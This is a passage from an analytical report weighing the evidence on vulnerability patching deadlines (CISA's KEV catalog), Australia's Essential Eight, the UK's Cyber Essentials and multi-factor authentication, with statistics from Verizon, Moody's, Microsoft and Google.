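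Severity explains part of the gap, because organisations fix critical flaws faster anyway. Nearly 60% of the listed flaws had the top severity rating, "critical", compared with 30% of the others. But even among critical flaws, organisations fixed the listed ones 2.6 times as fast as the unlisted ones, and among flaws one grade lower, 1.8 times as fast. Among medium-severity flaws, there was almost no difference.

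The remaining difference could come from the listing itself or from everything that accompanies it. A flaw enters the catalog because attackers are using it, and that also brings news coverage, vendor warnings and alarmed customers. Two of Edwards's results suggest that these matter a great deal. Within the catalog, organisations fixed flaws linked to ransomware 2.5 times as fast as the rest, a gap that listing can't explain because CISA had listed them all. Medium-severity flaws also didn't benefit from being listed, as they should have if listing were enough to get a flaw fixed. The clock also started when Bitsight first saw a flaw, not when CISA listed it, so some of the fast repairs may have come before the listing.

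Comparing federal agencies with other organisations is more useful, because both groups face the same flaws and read the same news, but CISA's deadlines bind only the agencies. Agencies fixed 63% more listed flaws by the deadline, a difference of about 15 percentage points. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, agencies fixed 53.6% on time and other organisations fixed 34.2%. This is reasonable evidence that binding deadlines get more flaws fixed on time than advice does.

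Agencies differ from other organisations in other ways too. Many are large, and Edwards found that larger organisations fix listed flaws faster. CISA also scans agencies' systems and sends them reports. The data begin after the directive took effect, so they cannot show whether agencies were already quicker in 2020. A better test would compare flaws that attackers started using at about the same time, some listed by CISA and some not. Lists like VulnCheck's would make that possible.

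Newer data on larger organisations show a much smaller gap than the factor of 3.5. In *Risks posed by unpatched software flaws vary by industry and region* (2026), the credit rating agency Moody's used Bitsight's scans to follow about 9,500 organisations that issue debt. The median time to fix was 87 days for listed flaws and 107 days for others, so organisations fixed listed flaws only about 1.2 times as fast. For listed flaws that ransomware groups use, the median was 59 days. Moody's counted only flaws that the scans first saw in the previous two years. This leaves out old, forgotten flaws, which probably account for much of Edwards's 621 days. Organisations seem to give listed flaws some priority, but how much depends heavily on which organisations and flaws a study includes.

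### Why the median repair time ranges from 9 to 174 days

In Verizon's 2026 report, more than 13,000 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the KEV flaws on their systems in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, according to CyberScoop. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days. Organisations also had nearly 50% more listed flaws to fix than the year before, according to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026).

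Qualys, which sells scanners and supplied Verizon with more than a billion repair records, puts the median at nine days (Abbasi, 2026, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*). The four medians measure different things, so they don't contradict each other.

| Source | What the clock measures | Organisations | Median for listed flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards | first seen from outside until no longer visible | 1.4 million of all kinds | 174 days |
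| Moody's | the same, for flaws first seen in the past two years | about 9,500 debt issuers | 87 days |
| Verizon | detection until the flaw is fully patched | more than 13,000 | 43 days |
| Abbasi | detection until closure, separately for each instance | users of Qualys scanners | 9 days |

Most of the difference between nine and 43 days probably comes from what counts as fixed. If a company has the same flaw on 100 laptops and patches 90 within nine days and the last ten on day 43, the median time to patch a laptop is nine days or less, but the time to fix the flaw on every laptop is 43 days. The longer figure is the better guide to danger because an attacker needs only one unpatched laptop.

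The difference between 43 and 87 days has other causes. Verizon's partners scan systems from the inside for organisations that have bought a scanner and can see the results. Bitsight scans any organisation from the outside, including those unaware of the flaw, and can detect only internet-facing systems and about 35% of listed flaws. The medians also treat unfixed flaws differently. Moody's median of 87 days is the point by which half of all flaws were no longer visible. Organisations in Verizon's data fully fixed only 26% of their listed flaws, too few to calculate a median across all of them, so the 43 days probably describe only the flaws they finished fixing. Including the rest would give a much longer time.

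Median closing times also don't reflect how much work organisations did. Abbasi writes that Qualys's customers closed more flaws in 2025 than in any earlier year, though their median time to close them did not change. But over four years, the number of instances of listed flaws, counting each affected machine separately, rose from 68.7 million to 527.3 million. The share still open four weeks after listing rose from 27% in 2024 to 35% in 2025, and the number still open at that point grew from 31 million to 184 million over the four years.

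In 2025 Qualys's customers patched 63.7 million instances of flaws before CISA added those flaws to its catalog. That was 30% more than the year before, but such early repairs fell from 16.6% to 12.1% of the total. Abbasi concludes that people cannot patch fast enough and that patching should be automated, which is a service Qualys sells. The counts do not depend on that conclusion, but they cover only the company's customers.

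### How soon attackers begin

Estimates of how quickly attacks begin differ even more. The security company Rapid7 followed 43 serious flaws that attackers newly exploited in the third quarter of 2026. For 34 of them, an attacker needed neither a login nor any action by a user. On average, attacks began three days after the flaw became public, and 71% began within a week (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). Moody's cites figures from Flashpoint, another security company, that put the average at 44 days in 2025, down from 115 in 2024. According to CISA's questions and answers on BOD 22-01, 42% of the flaws that attackers use are exploited on the day of disclosure, 50% within two days and 75% within 28 days.

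The average time to first attack is a poor summary, because a few flaws that attackers first use years later can raise it from days to months. The result also depends on which flaws a study covers, since a study that follows only recent flaws cannot include any that attackers will first use next year. The dates of first attack are the weakest part of the data.

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, traced the earliest recorded attack date for each of 3,758 flaws back to its source. These were all the flaws with evidence of exploitation, as of 3 November 2026, in an open database that combines vulnerability records with several catalogs of exploited flaws. CIRCL, Luxembourg's national incident response centre, runs the database and employs both researchers.

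For 2,401 of these flaws, the date was the day a catalog listed the flaw. Only 875 dates came from direct observation, nearly all by honeypots, which are decoy machines that record attacks on them. Catalogs also add flaws in bulk. CISA listed 287 on 3 November 2021, its catalog's first day, though attackers had been using many of them for years. In all, 1,041 of the dates fell on days when a catalog published a batch or the database imported one.

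Without those batch days, the median time from disclosure to recorded exploitation was 298 days, about a hundred times Rapid7's average. Most of that time is probably the delay between the first attack and the catalog listing. An accurate listing date falls on or after the day of the first attack, so using it as the date of exploitation can make attackers look slower than they were.

Small errors in the records changed the results a lot. In an earlier run, 40% of the "exploitation" dates were actually the dates when someone published attack code, because one data feed had mislabeled them. Correcting the label cut the number of flaws apparently exploited before disclosure from 458 to 86. Another catalog had filled in missing listing dates with the flaw's publication time, which alone would have raised the same count from 69 to 157 in the final data.

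Patch dates are even scarcer, recorded for only 590 of the 3,758 flaws (15.7%). In 59 cases the recorded patch clearly came after the recorded exploitation, by a median of 7.6 days. But this gap is mostly the time between a catalog listing and the first fix from a distributor such as Red Hat, which repackages other people's software and may publish a fix long after the original developer. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy conclude that the gap is neither an upper nor a lower limit on how long people were exposed. Their findings are a reason to test any conclusion against a range of attack times, but they don't disprove Rapid7's 71%, because Rapid7 selects and dates its own cases.

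### The race in numbers

A simple model shows how much patching speed matters. Suppose that the time until an owner patches a flaw and the time until attacks begin are independent of each other. Suppose also that both follow an exponential distribution, which means that the chance of the event happening in the next day, if it has not happened yet, is always the same. If the median time is m days, the event happens at a rate of ln 2 / m per day. When two such events race, the chance that one comes first is its share of the combined rate. With m_p for the median patching time and m_e for the median time to exploitation, this gives

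P(patch first) = (ln 2 / m_p) / (ln 2 / m_p + ln 2 / m_e) = m_e / (m_e + m_p)

With Verizon's figures of 43 days for patching and seven days for exploitation, owners patch before exploitation 14% of the time (7 / 50). A median patching time of three days would raise that to 70% (7 / 10).

Seven days is a cautious choice. If the time to attack follows an exponential distribution and 71% of attacks begin within a week, the median is about four days. Under the same distribution, Flashpoint's average of 44 days gives a median of about 30. The table shows how often the patch comes first in each case.

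| Median time to patch | Attacks begin after 4 days | After 7 days | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 57% | 70% | 91% |
| 14 days | 22% | 33% | 68% |
| 43 days | 9% | 14% | 41% |
| 87 days | 4% | 7% | 26% |

The gains from faster patching are very uneven. If attacks come after seven days, halving the patching time from 43 days to about 21 raises the owner's chance of patching first from 14% to 25%. Each day saved adds about 0.3 percentage points at around 43 days, and about seven at around three days. By this measure, an organisation that is far behind gains little from becoming slightly faster. CISA's choice of three days for the worst flaws therefore makes more sense than a general request to patch faster.

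The chance of winning the race is not the chance of escaping compromise, because the attack times above refer to the first attack on anyone, anywhere. An organisation is compromised only if attackers also reach it before it patches. Suppose, as an invented example, that once attacks have begun, an attacker tries the flaw on any particular organisation about once a year on average. With a median patching time of 43 days, the chance of an attack on the unpatched system is then about 12%, compared with an 86% chance of losing the race. With a median of three days, the chance of an attack is about 0.4%. Fast patching looks much more valuable by this measure because it also shortens the time in which a late attacker can arrive. For the same reason, patching is still worthwhile after attacks have begun.

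Other simplifications make the model too pessimistic. It assumes that patching and attacks are independent, but owners hurry to patch when they hear that attacks have begun, as the faster repair of ransomware flaws suggests. It would also count a system as exposed even if the owner had blocked access to it before the patch was ready.

Some of the model's assumptions make it too optimistic. An exponential distribution implies that owners eventually fix everything, but in Qualys's data about 9% of instances, some 47 million, had no realistic prospect of repair. A large organisation also has many machines to patch, and an attacker needs to reach only one of them first. If CISA's figure is right and attackers use 42% of exploited flaws on the day of disclosure, even an owner who patches the next morning fixes those flaws after attacks have begun. The model also treats the attacker's options as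 fixed, so it cannot show whether an attacker who finds one flaw closed tries another.

### Replaying attacks by state-backed groups

*Software Updates Strategies* (Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci, 2022) uses recorded attacks instead of assuming the shape of the distributions. It covers 350 campaigns between 2008 and 2020 by 86 advanced persistent threats, which are well-resourced groups that usually work for a state. For each campaign, the researchers recorded which flaws the attackers used and which software versions those flaws affected. They then examined which campaigns could have succeeded against an organisation that installed every update on the day of release, and against organisations that took between one and seven months.

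Most of the campaigns exploited flaws that were already public, although the groups behind them have a reputation for using zero-days. Waiting one month to update multiplied the odds of compromise by 4.9 compared with updating immediately, and waiting three months multiplied them by 9.1. The risk of compromise rose by a smaller factor than the odds, because even an organisation that updated immediately would have been compromised by 14% to 33% of the attacks.

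The most useful result for the idea behind CISA's KEV catalog is that an organisation installing only the versions that fixed publicly known flaws would have made 12% of all possible updates, with no significant change in its odds of compromise. This supports the claim that owners can safely postpone most updates. It does not test the catalog itself, because attackers may not have used every publicly known flaw.

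The method also holds the attackers' behaviour fixed, so it probably overestimates the benefit against a patient attacker with other options. The data cover only known campaigns, and those that relied on unknown flaws are the most likely to be missing.

### From faster patching to fewer compromises

Edwards, Verizon and Qualys measured how long flaws stayed open, not how often attackers got in through them. Moody's compared exposure with later incidents and found that sectors in which more organisations had listed flaws open for at least 45 days went on to have more cyber incidents. Exposure came before the incidents, but the comparison is between whole sectors, and organisation size is an obvious confounder. In Moody's data, 78% of the tenth of organisations with the most internet-facing systems had old listed flaws, compared with 7.2% of the tenth with the fewest. Moody's has also found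 that larger organisations have disproportionately many incidents. A sector of large organisations with many internet-facing systems would therefore have more open flaws and more incidents even if the flaws caused none of the incidents.

None of this links the catalog to fewer compromises. A study would have to compare intrusions at federal agencies with those at similar organisations outside CISA's authority, before and after November 2021. The yearly status report that BOD 22-01 required of CISA covered how agencies were carrying out the directive, not how many intrusions they suffered. Insurance claims come closer to measuring compromises, though nobody collected them to test the catalog.

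BOD 26-04 could produce some of the missing data. Agencies must now look for intruders whenever they patch the most dangerous listed flaws, so they will learn how often attackers got in before the patch. If CISA published those results with the time each agency took to patch, researchers could see whether agencies that patched within three days found fewer intruders than those that took two weeks.

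## Baseline programmes: the Essential Eight and Cyber Essentials

A list of exploited flaws is little help against an attacker who has a valid password, as the one at Advanced did. Baseline programmes address more attack routes, including stolen logins. Officials have defended two of them, Australia's Essential Eight and the UK's Cyber Essentials, by saying that the original Australian controls would have stopped 85% of targeted intrusions and that certified British organisations are 92% less likely to make an insurance claim. The 85% figure is an expert judgement about past cases, and the 92% figure comes from comparing two groups that probably differ in other ways too.

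### The eight controls and the maturity levels

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, published the Essential Eight in 2017. The table gives an example of what ASD asks for under each control at the scheme's lowest level, taken from its *Essential Eight maturity model* (2017, last updated November 2023).

| Control | Example of a Level One requirement | What it blocks |
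|---|---|---|
| Patch applications | fix critical flaws in online services, and any with a working exploit, within 48 hours | attacks through known flaws in online services, browsers and office programs |
| Patch operating systems | the same 48 hours for internet-facing servers, a month for staff computers | attacks through known flaws in Windows and similar systems |
| Multi-factor authentication | a second proof of identity for online services that hold sensitive data | logins with stolen or guessed passwords |
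| Restrict administrative privileges | separate administrator accounts, normally without email or web access | an intruder's spread from one machine to others |
| Application control | only approved programs run on staff computers | malicious programs, including ones that antivirus software misses |
| Restrict Microsoft Office macros | no macros in files from the internet | small programs hidden in documents |
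| User application hardening | browsers ignore web advertisements and Java from the internet | malicious code on web pages |
| Regular backups | copies that ordinary accounts cannot change, and practice in restoring them | nothing, but they limit the damage |

ASD defines each maturity level by the attacker it should stop. Level One is meant to stop attackers who will take any victim and rely on widely available tools, such as a public exploit for an unpatched service. Level Two attackers spend somewhat more time on a target and on their tools. For example, they phish for passwords and get around weak forms of MFA. Level Three attackers adapt to each victim and depend much less on public tools. They may steal the token that keeps a user logged in, which gets them past even strong MFA. An organisation that falls short of Level One is at Level Zero.

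ASD tells organisations to plan for techniques rather than named groups, because one group may use advanced techniques against one target and basic techniques against another. It concedes that Level Three will not stop attackers "willing and able to invest enough time, money and effort". The levels therefore rank attackers largely by how much effort they will spend, which the work-averse model also depends on. An attacker for whom effort is almost no burden does not fit neatly into any level.

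Even the lowest level is demanding. Its 48-hour limit is a day shorter than the shortest deadline CISA sets for US agencies, and far shorter than the 43-day median in Verizon's data. An organisation's overall level is set by its weakest control, so an organisation that reaches Level Three on seven controls and Level One on the eighth is at Level One.

### Where the 85% comes from

The 85% figure applies to the four essential controls ASD had before it expanded the list to eight. In *Strategies to Mitigate Targeted Cyber Intrusions* (2010), the agency, then called the Defence Signals Directorate (DSD), ranked 35 strategies and estimated that the first four could have prevented at least 70% of the targeted intrusions it had responded to in 2009.

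The 85% figure appears to date from 21 July 2011. In its revised *Strategies to Mitigate Targeted Cyber Intrusions* (2011), the Defence Signals Directorate kept the 70% figure for 2009 and added that the top four strategies, adopted as a package, would have prevented at least 85% of the intrusions it responded to in 2010. The four were patching applications, patching operating systems, limiting administrator rights and allowing only approved programs to run.

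DSD based the list on incidents across the Australian government, many of which began with an email tailored to the recipient. The agency itself judged which intrusions the controls would have stopped, and did not publish the number of cases or its method. In 2012 it said it had detected and responded to thousands of intrusions since early 2010, but gave no annual figures.

The wording changed in the Defence Signals Directorate's *Top four mitigation strategies to protect your ICT system* (2012), where the 85% referred to intrusions in 2011 that used "unsophisticated techniques that would have been mitigated" by the four controls. "Mitigated" is weaker than "prevented", and DSD did not define it. Its lists divide an intrusion into three stages: malicious code runs on someone's computer, the code spreads through the network, and the attacker copies data out. DSD rated patching applications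 as useful only at the first stage, and limiting administrator rights as useful mainly at the second. A case in which the attacker took over one laptop and got no further could therefore count as mitigated, although it would still be a compromise.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Strategies to Mitigate Targeted Cyber Intrusions* (2014) also drops the year, applying the 85% to the intrusions the agency "responds to". Lewis (2013), in a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had already claimed more, writing that agencies and companies that adopted the measures "saw risk fall by 85 percent" and sometimes to zero. That would be a measured reduction among organisations that had the controls, whereas DSD's published figure was a judgement about intrusions that had already succeeded.

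The difference matters because a reviewer who reads an incident file can find a step that a control would have blocked but cannot know what would have happened next. The reduction an organisation could expect is roughly

reduction = s × w × (1 − r)

Here s is the share of intrusions that include a step the controls could block, which is DSD's 85%. Of those intrusions, w is the share in which the control would have been working on the machine the attacker used, and r is the share of blocked attackers who would have found another way in. With invented figures of 80% for w and 30% for r, the reduction is 0.85 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 48%. Treating the 85% as the reduction in risk assumes that the controls never fail and that blocked attackers always give up. The second assumption is especially doubtful here, because someone who writes an email for one official has already chosen the victim and is likely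 to try again.

DSD's files, like the ICO's, cover only victims. They also omit intrusions that nobody noticed. Those intrusions probably used better techniques than the intrusions DSD caught, so omitting them would make s too high.

The mix of attacks has changed as well. In 2011 DSD ranked MFA only 16th of its 35 strategies. In 2017 ASD added it to the essential list along with macro restrictions and application hardening, according to iTnews' *Overhaul of ASD's Top 4 cyber threat strategies*. The 85% figure is reasonable evidence for the narrower claim that most of the intrusions DSD saw around 2010 used techniques with a known remedy. Later records also show attackers reusing the same few routes.

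### How many government bodies reach Level Two

Since July 2022 the Australian government has required its core departments and agencies to reach Level Two on all eight controls. The Australian Signals Directorate surveys them every year, along with government-owned companies and other bodies that the rule does not bind. Its report *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2025) covers responses from 180 bodies, 94% of those surveyed. Of these, 22% had reached Level Two overall by the middle of 2025, compared with 15% in 2024 and 25% in 2023.

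| Share of bodies at Level Two or higher | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch applications | 44% | 45% | 56% |
| Patch operating systems | 46% | 51% | 62% |
| Multi-factor authentication | 54% | 23% | 34% |
| Restrict administrative privileges | 40% | 31% | 46% |
| Application control | 57% | 36% | 48% |
| Restrict Microsoft Office macros | 64% | 68% | 81% |
| User application hardening | 48% | 37% | 49% |
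| Regular backups | 70% | 59% | 67% |
| All eight | 25% | 15% | 22% |

The MFA figure fell from 54% to 23% in one year, after ASD raised the Level Two standard in November 2023 to require phishing-resistant MFA. Some bodies had previously counted weaker methods, such as security questions, so the fall does not mean that agencies switched MFA off. ASD also tightened the requirements for application control and backups, so the figures before and after that date measure compliance with different standards.

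In 2025, 22% of bodies reached Level Two on all eight controls (bottom row). If reaching it on one control had nothing to do with reaching it on another, that share would be the product of the eight percentages above it, which is less than 1%. The same bodies therefore tend to do well on every control, so any link between a single control and fewer compromises would be badly confounded.

The bodies assess themselves, and they may count substitutes for a control they cannot fully implement. The 22% includes such substitutes, according to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026). IDM's *Parliament House Falls Short on Essential Eight* describes an audit of the department that runs Australia's parliament. The department relied on substitutes for seven controls, and all seven fell short of the required standard. The true share at Level Two may therefore be lower than 22%. Fifty-nine per cent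 of bodies told ASD that old technology had affected their ability to implement the controls.

None of this shows whether bodies at Level Two suffer fewer compromises. ASD responded to 408 incidents reported by government bodies in the year to June 2025 and 406 in the year before, but it does not break these totals down by maturity level. The flat total is not evidence that the controls failed, even though more bodies reached Level Two over the same period, because ASD's count includes events that were merely likely to harm operations, and only 35% of bodies reported at least half of the incidents they saw.

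ASD holds both the survey answers and the incident reports, so it could compare the roughly 40 bodies at Level Two with the other 140 without naming any of them. Bodies with good logging notice and report more incidents, which would make the controls look less effective than they are. Counting only confirmed compromises, including those that ASD finds itself, would reduce this bias.

### The replacement launched in 2026

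The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) is replacing the Essential Eight with *ASD Essentials*, which it launched on 15 October 2026. The new framework has separate chapters for office IT, cloud services and operational technology (the systems that run physical equipment). In June, iTnews' *ASD to retire Essential Eight cyber security framework within next two years* reported that Chris Horlyck, a senior ASD official, expected the agency to begin phasing out the old framework after about 12 months and to retire it after 24. In the meantime, ASD is maintaining both, and organisations must keep meeting their current legal obligations until regulators announce changes.

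Horlyck gave two reasons for the change. ASD had designed the Essential Eight for offices that ran their own servers, before cloud services were common. ASD had also kept adding new attack techniques to the existing levels, so organisations seemed to go backwards even though their security had not got worse.

According to Information Age's *ASD overhauls Essential Eight with new cyber framework* (2026), the new framework sets out outcomes to achieve, actions that lead to them, and groups of systems with similar risks, and gives each area its own maturity rating. Prins Ralston, who heads the Australian Computer Society, told the magazine that the question used to be whether an organisation had ticked the box and is now whether its security works. He prefers the new question but doubts that smaller companies can find people qualified to answer it. The change also makes research harder, because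 two assessors are more likely to agree on whether a company blocks macros than on whether it has achieved an outcome, and future ratings will not be comparable with the figures since 2023.

Some critics wanted changes to deal with AI. The strategist Ghaith Kayed, quoted in IDM's *ASD Flags Next Generation of Essential Eight* (2026), argues that ASD built the eight controls for conventional malware, phishing and privilege escalation, and proposes two more, on the integrity of AI systems and the origin of data. The new controls would mainly protect an organisation's own AI systems. The original eight would still apply to an AI attacker that uses a stolen password or an old flaw.

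### Cyber Essentials and the attackers it covers

The UK's scheme grew out of a similar review of past cases. Anne W's *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, an official history on the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) website, describes how the centre's forerunner investigated attacks on several large organisations. The forerunner judged that the attackers were capable but did not use cutting-edge techniques, and that one or more of five controls would have stopped each attack from progressing. The government launched a certificate for those five controls in 2014 and has required it for some public contracts.

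The five Cyber Essentials controls are firewalls, secure configuration, security updates, control of user accounts and malware protection. Secure configuration includes changing default passwords and removing unneeded software. The list overlaps heavily with the Essential Eight but leaves out backups.

According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), Cyber Essentials covers the most common attacks from the internet, by people who may have little technical skill and who use readily available tools. These attackers are similar to those in ASD's Level One. The scheme offers no assurance against a group that builds its own exploits.

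For the basic Cyber Essentials certificate, an organisation assesses itself and a certification body verifies the answers. Cyber Essentials Plus adds independent tests on a sample of the organisation's systems. A certificate lasts a year and covers only the systems within its stated scope, and Advanced's scope excluded the health network.

### The 200 sampled vulnerabilities

The main technical evidence for the five controls is a test by Such and colleagues on four fictional firms. The controls fully or partly dealt with 135 of the 137 relevant vulnerabilities (98.5%).

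This result has also been overstated. DSIT rounds it to 99% of internet-originating vulnerabilities "mitigated", and later describes the controls as able to "stop up to 99%" of them. Both descriptions omit the word "partly". DSIT adds that no vulnerabilities were mitigated without the controls, but that compares the scheme with having no protection at all, and few real firms have none.

Random sampling gives every published flaw the same weight, whether or not anyone has ever attacked it. If attackers use 4% to 6% of published flaws, a random sample of 200 contains about 8 to 12 that they use, so most of the test concerns flaws that would never have led to a compromise. The flaws attackers use most might be easier to block than the average flaw, but attackers favour them partly because they keep working against real organisations. A list of published flaws also leaves out undisclosed flaws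 and routes that don't need a flaw, such as a stolen password.

The assumption that firms patch promptly also inflates the score. Most published flaws have a fix, so a firm that installs every fix at once will pass most of the test by definition. Suppose, for illustration, that patching accounts for 100 of the 135 successes and the other controls for 35. A firm that fails to install a quarter of the patches then has 27 open flaws instead of two, and its score falls from 98.5% to 80%. An attacker needs only one of those flaws. Missing a quarter of patches is mild compared with the lapses in Verizon's data.

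The test shows that the five controls cover most published flaws if a firm applies them fully. It can't show how often certified firms do so, or how many attacks the controls would stop.

### The 92% claim

Officials also cite insurance claims, a better measure of real harm. Feryal Clark, then the UK's cyber security minister, said in the speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* on 23 October 2024 that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make a claim than uncertified ones. Clark presented this as proof that the scheme improves security, but did not name the source of the data. The NCSC's Anne W later attributed it to the provider of the free cyber insurance that comes with certification.

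The DSIT evaluation, which the government published on the day of the speech, cites the NCSC's 2023 annual review for a figure of 80%. That review found that certified organisations made 80% fewer claims in 2022 than organisations with the same insurance policy but no certificate. The 92% figure uses more recent data, and neither official described the comparison group beyond saying it was organisations "without" certification. The government may have repeated the calculation with a later year's claims, or the groups may have changed. Nobody has publicly explained the difference.

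An 80% reduction leaves a relative risk of 0.2 and a 92% reduction leaves 0.08, so the apparent risk among certified organisations fell by more than half between the two figures. When claims are rare, a few of them can easily produce a change this large. If 1% of uncertified organisations claim in a year, then among 10,000 certified ones an 80% reduction means 20 claims and a 92% reduction means eight. The two figures could therefore differ by only a dozen claims, and the officials published neither the number of claims nor the size of the groups.

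They also mentioned no adjustment for size, industry or existing security. Comparing holders of the same policy removes differences in coverage, but the organisations may still differ in many other ways. A company that gets the insurance free with its certificate may have no particular reason to expect an attack, and may even forget that it has cover, whereas a company that buys the policy has often decided that it faces a real risk. Lower risk and forgotten cover would each reduce claims in the certified group, even if the five controls had no effect.

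DSIT suggests that certified organisations may also be more inclined towards good security, and those it surveyed thought they would very likely have adopted the controls without the certificate. If so, much of the difference in claims would exist even without the scheme. The controls could still be effective, since some uncertified firms presumably have them too.

A better comparison would use organisations that get certified because a customer requires it. In DSIT's survey, 35% of certified organisations gave government contracts as their main reason for first getting certified. Six large British banks and building societies, including Barclays and Lloyds, have agreed to explore a bigger role for Cyber Essentials in their supplier checks. If some of them began to require it, researchers could compare their suppliers' insurance claims before and after the change with those of similar suppliers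 whose customers did not require it. This would reduce the bias that arises when more careful firms are more likely to choose certification.

Even if the 92% figure were perfectly accurate, it would measure a reduction in insurance claims, not in compromise. Many victims never claim, because they do not notice the intrusion or the loss is too small. Unlike the test on fictional firms, the figure concerns real losses, and a gap of 80% or 92% is large enough that some true benefit is plausible. How much of the gap would remain after adjustment is unknown.

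### What certified organisations told the government

DSIT commissioned the evaluation from Pye Tait Consulting in July 2023, partly to find out whether the scheme had made the UK economy more resilient. The consultants surveyed 606 organisations with a current or lapsed certificate and 516 that had never had one. They also interviewed 33 of the certified organisations, studied three in depth, and reviewed existing evidence, including the test by Such and colleagues and the 80% figure.

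Of the certified organisations surveyed, 82% were confident that the controls protect against common threats, 85% believed the scheme had improved their understanding of the risks, and 91% felt more confident of being protected in an attack. About three quarters reported taking security measures beyond the five controls.

Most of these answers measure belief, which is weak evidence here because organisations that had never been certified rated their own understanding and confidence about as highly. The evaluation attributes the uncertified group's high ratings to overconfidence, partly because several certified organisations said in interviews that the process had revealed weaknesses they had not known about. That is plausible, but the certified organisations could be overconfident too.

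The groups differed most clearly in how worried they were about an attack. Certified organisations rated their concern at 5.8 out of 10, and the others at 3.7. The evaluation treats this as a sign that the scheme makes people more aware of risk. But worried organisations may also be more likely to seek certification, and a single survey can't distinguish the two explanations.

Survey respondents were much less certain when the questions came closer to actual incidents. Only 8% of certified organisations had noticed fewer incidents since using the scheme to manage risks from suppliers, and 57% found it too difficult to judge, although Clark had said in the speech that organisations whose suppliers must hold the certificate "experience fewer third party cyber incidents". The survey supports the conclusion that certificate holders value the certificate and that some improved their security while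 getting it, which is weaker than the evaluation's conclusion that Cyber Essentials protects organisations of all sizes.

Among 53 organisations certified to ISO 27001, a broader international standard for managing information security, but not to Cyber Essentials, 42% said they met only some of the five Cyber Essentials controls. ISO 27001 certification evidently does not guarantee that these basic controls are in place. Almost three quarters of the organisations that had never held Cyber Essentials used no other security scheme or standard.

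### How few organisations take part

By late 2024 the UK had issued nearly 190,000 Cyber Essentials certificates, but that total includes renewals, and most of the certificates had expired because each lasts only a year. Clark put the number issued in the previous two years at almost 90,000, or about 45,000 a year. The UK has roughly 1.4 million businesses with employees, so about 3% would have held a certificate at any time if each had gone to a different business. The true share is lower because charities and public bodies hold certificates too.

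With uptake this low, the scheme can have had only a limited effect on the national total of compromises, however well it protects its members. If the certificate removed 92% of the risk for 3% of businesses, and those businesses had average risk beforehand, total compromises would fall by less than 3%. The fall would be smaller if blocked attackers moved on to the 97% of businesses without a certificate.

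## Evidence from protecting logins

Accounts are much easier to study than organisations. A provider such as Microsoft or Google runs hundreds of millions of similar accounts, records both failed and successful logins, and can often tell afterwards whether the owner was the one who logged in. It can turn on a protection for only some users, or for everyone from a set date. The strongest evidence that any single control reduces compromise comes from studies of accounts, which found that MFA cuts the risk to an account by about 99%. Insurance data show a much smaller benefit for companies that adopt MFA.

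### Business accounts with and without MFA

The 99% figure comes from Azure Active Directory, a Microsoft service that staff at many organisations use to log in. *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023) compared its business accounts with and without MFA between April and September 2022. The researchers estimated that attackers compromised 0.0079% of the accounts with MFA and 1.0071% of those without it, a 99.2% lower risk. All six researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells the service.

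The researchers estimated the number of compromises with the benchmark-multiplier method, which epidemiologists use to study hidden behaviour such as drug use. They could not count compromises directly because a user who finds an intruder may change the password and tell nobody, and Microsoft has too many accounts to check each one by hand. Specialists reviewed the logs of a sample of suspicious sessions and confirmed which accounts attackers had taken over. The researchers then used a random sample of accounts to estimate what share of all compromises these confirmed cases represented, and divided the number of confirmed cases by that share.

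| | With MFA | Without MFA |
|---|---|---|
| Compromises that specialists confirmed | 1,525 | 15,195 |
| Estimated share of all compromises | 2.20% to 3.01% | 0.18% to 0.26% |
| Estimated total compromises | 59,414 | 7,085,925 |
| Accounts compromised | 0.0079% | 1.0071% |

Specialists caught about one in 39 compromises of accounts with MFA but only one in 466 compromises of accounts without it. The bottom two rows imply about 750 million accounts with MFA and 700 million without, so the confirmed cases alone would suggest that MFA reduces compromise by about 91%. Correcting for the difference in detection raises this to 99%. The correction is hard to judge because Meyer and colleagues do not explain how they recognised compromised accounts in the random sample that no specialist had reviewed. But if specialists had caught the same share of compromises in both groups, the reduction would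 still be about 91%.

The comparison may also be confounded, because each customer's administrators decide whether to require MFA, and careful administrators probably insist on better passwords too. A second test avoids this problem. The researchers examined 128,000 accounts whose passwords had leaked, over the 30 days before Microsoft discovered the leak. Attackers had demonstrably tried the leaked password on 7,861 of the accounts with MFA. MFA stopped 98.6% of these attacks, and since the attackers already had the right password, better passwords cannot explain the result.

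The type of second factor made some difference. Codes sent by text message stopped 98.3% of the attacks and Microsoft's authenticator app stopped about 99%. Meyer and colleagues describe text messages as 40.8% less effective, but that figure is the relative difference between the failure rates, 1.66% for text messages and about 1% for the app.

### How protection falls as attackers try harder

Google's researchers, working with New York University, separated attackers by the effort they put in. Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, studied what happened when Google asked for a second proof of identity because a login looked suspicious. They covered more than 350,000 hijacking attempts from early 2018, which fell into three groups:

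- 300,000 came from bots, programs that try stolen or guessed passwords on huge numbers of accounts.
- 50,867 came from phishers who already had the user's password.
- 453 came from attackers who had singled out particular people, 214 accounts in all.

The researchers identified the phishing and targeted attacks from separate intelligence, so those results do not depend on Google's own alarms. They also checked 100 bot sessions and 100 phishing sessions by hand, and all were real hijacking attempts. The table gives the share of challenges that attackers failed to pass, with 95% margins of error.

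| Second proof | Bots | Bulk phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling a registered phone number | 100% ± 16 | 26% ± 1 | 50% ± 20 |
| Code sent to a backup email address | 100% ± 1 | 92% ± 3 | too few cases |
| Code sent by text message | 100% ± 1 | 96% ± 1 | 76% ± 6 |
| Approving a prompt on a phone | 100% ± 1 | 99% ± 1 | 90% ± 9 |
| Physical security key | 100% ± 25 | 100% ± 28 | stopped 2 of 2 |

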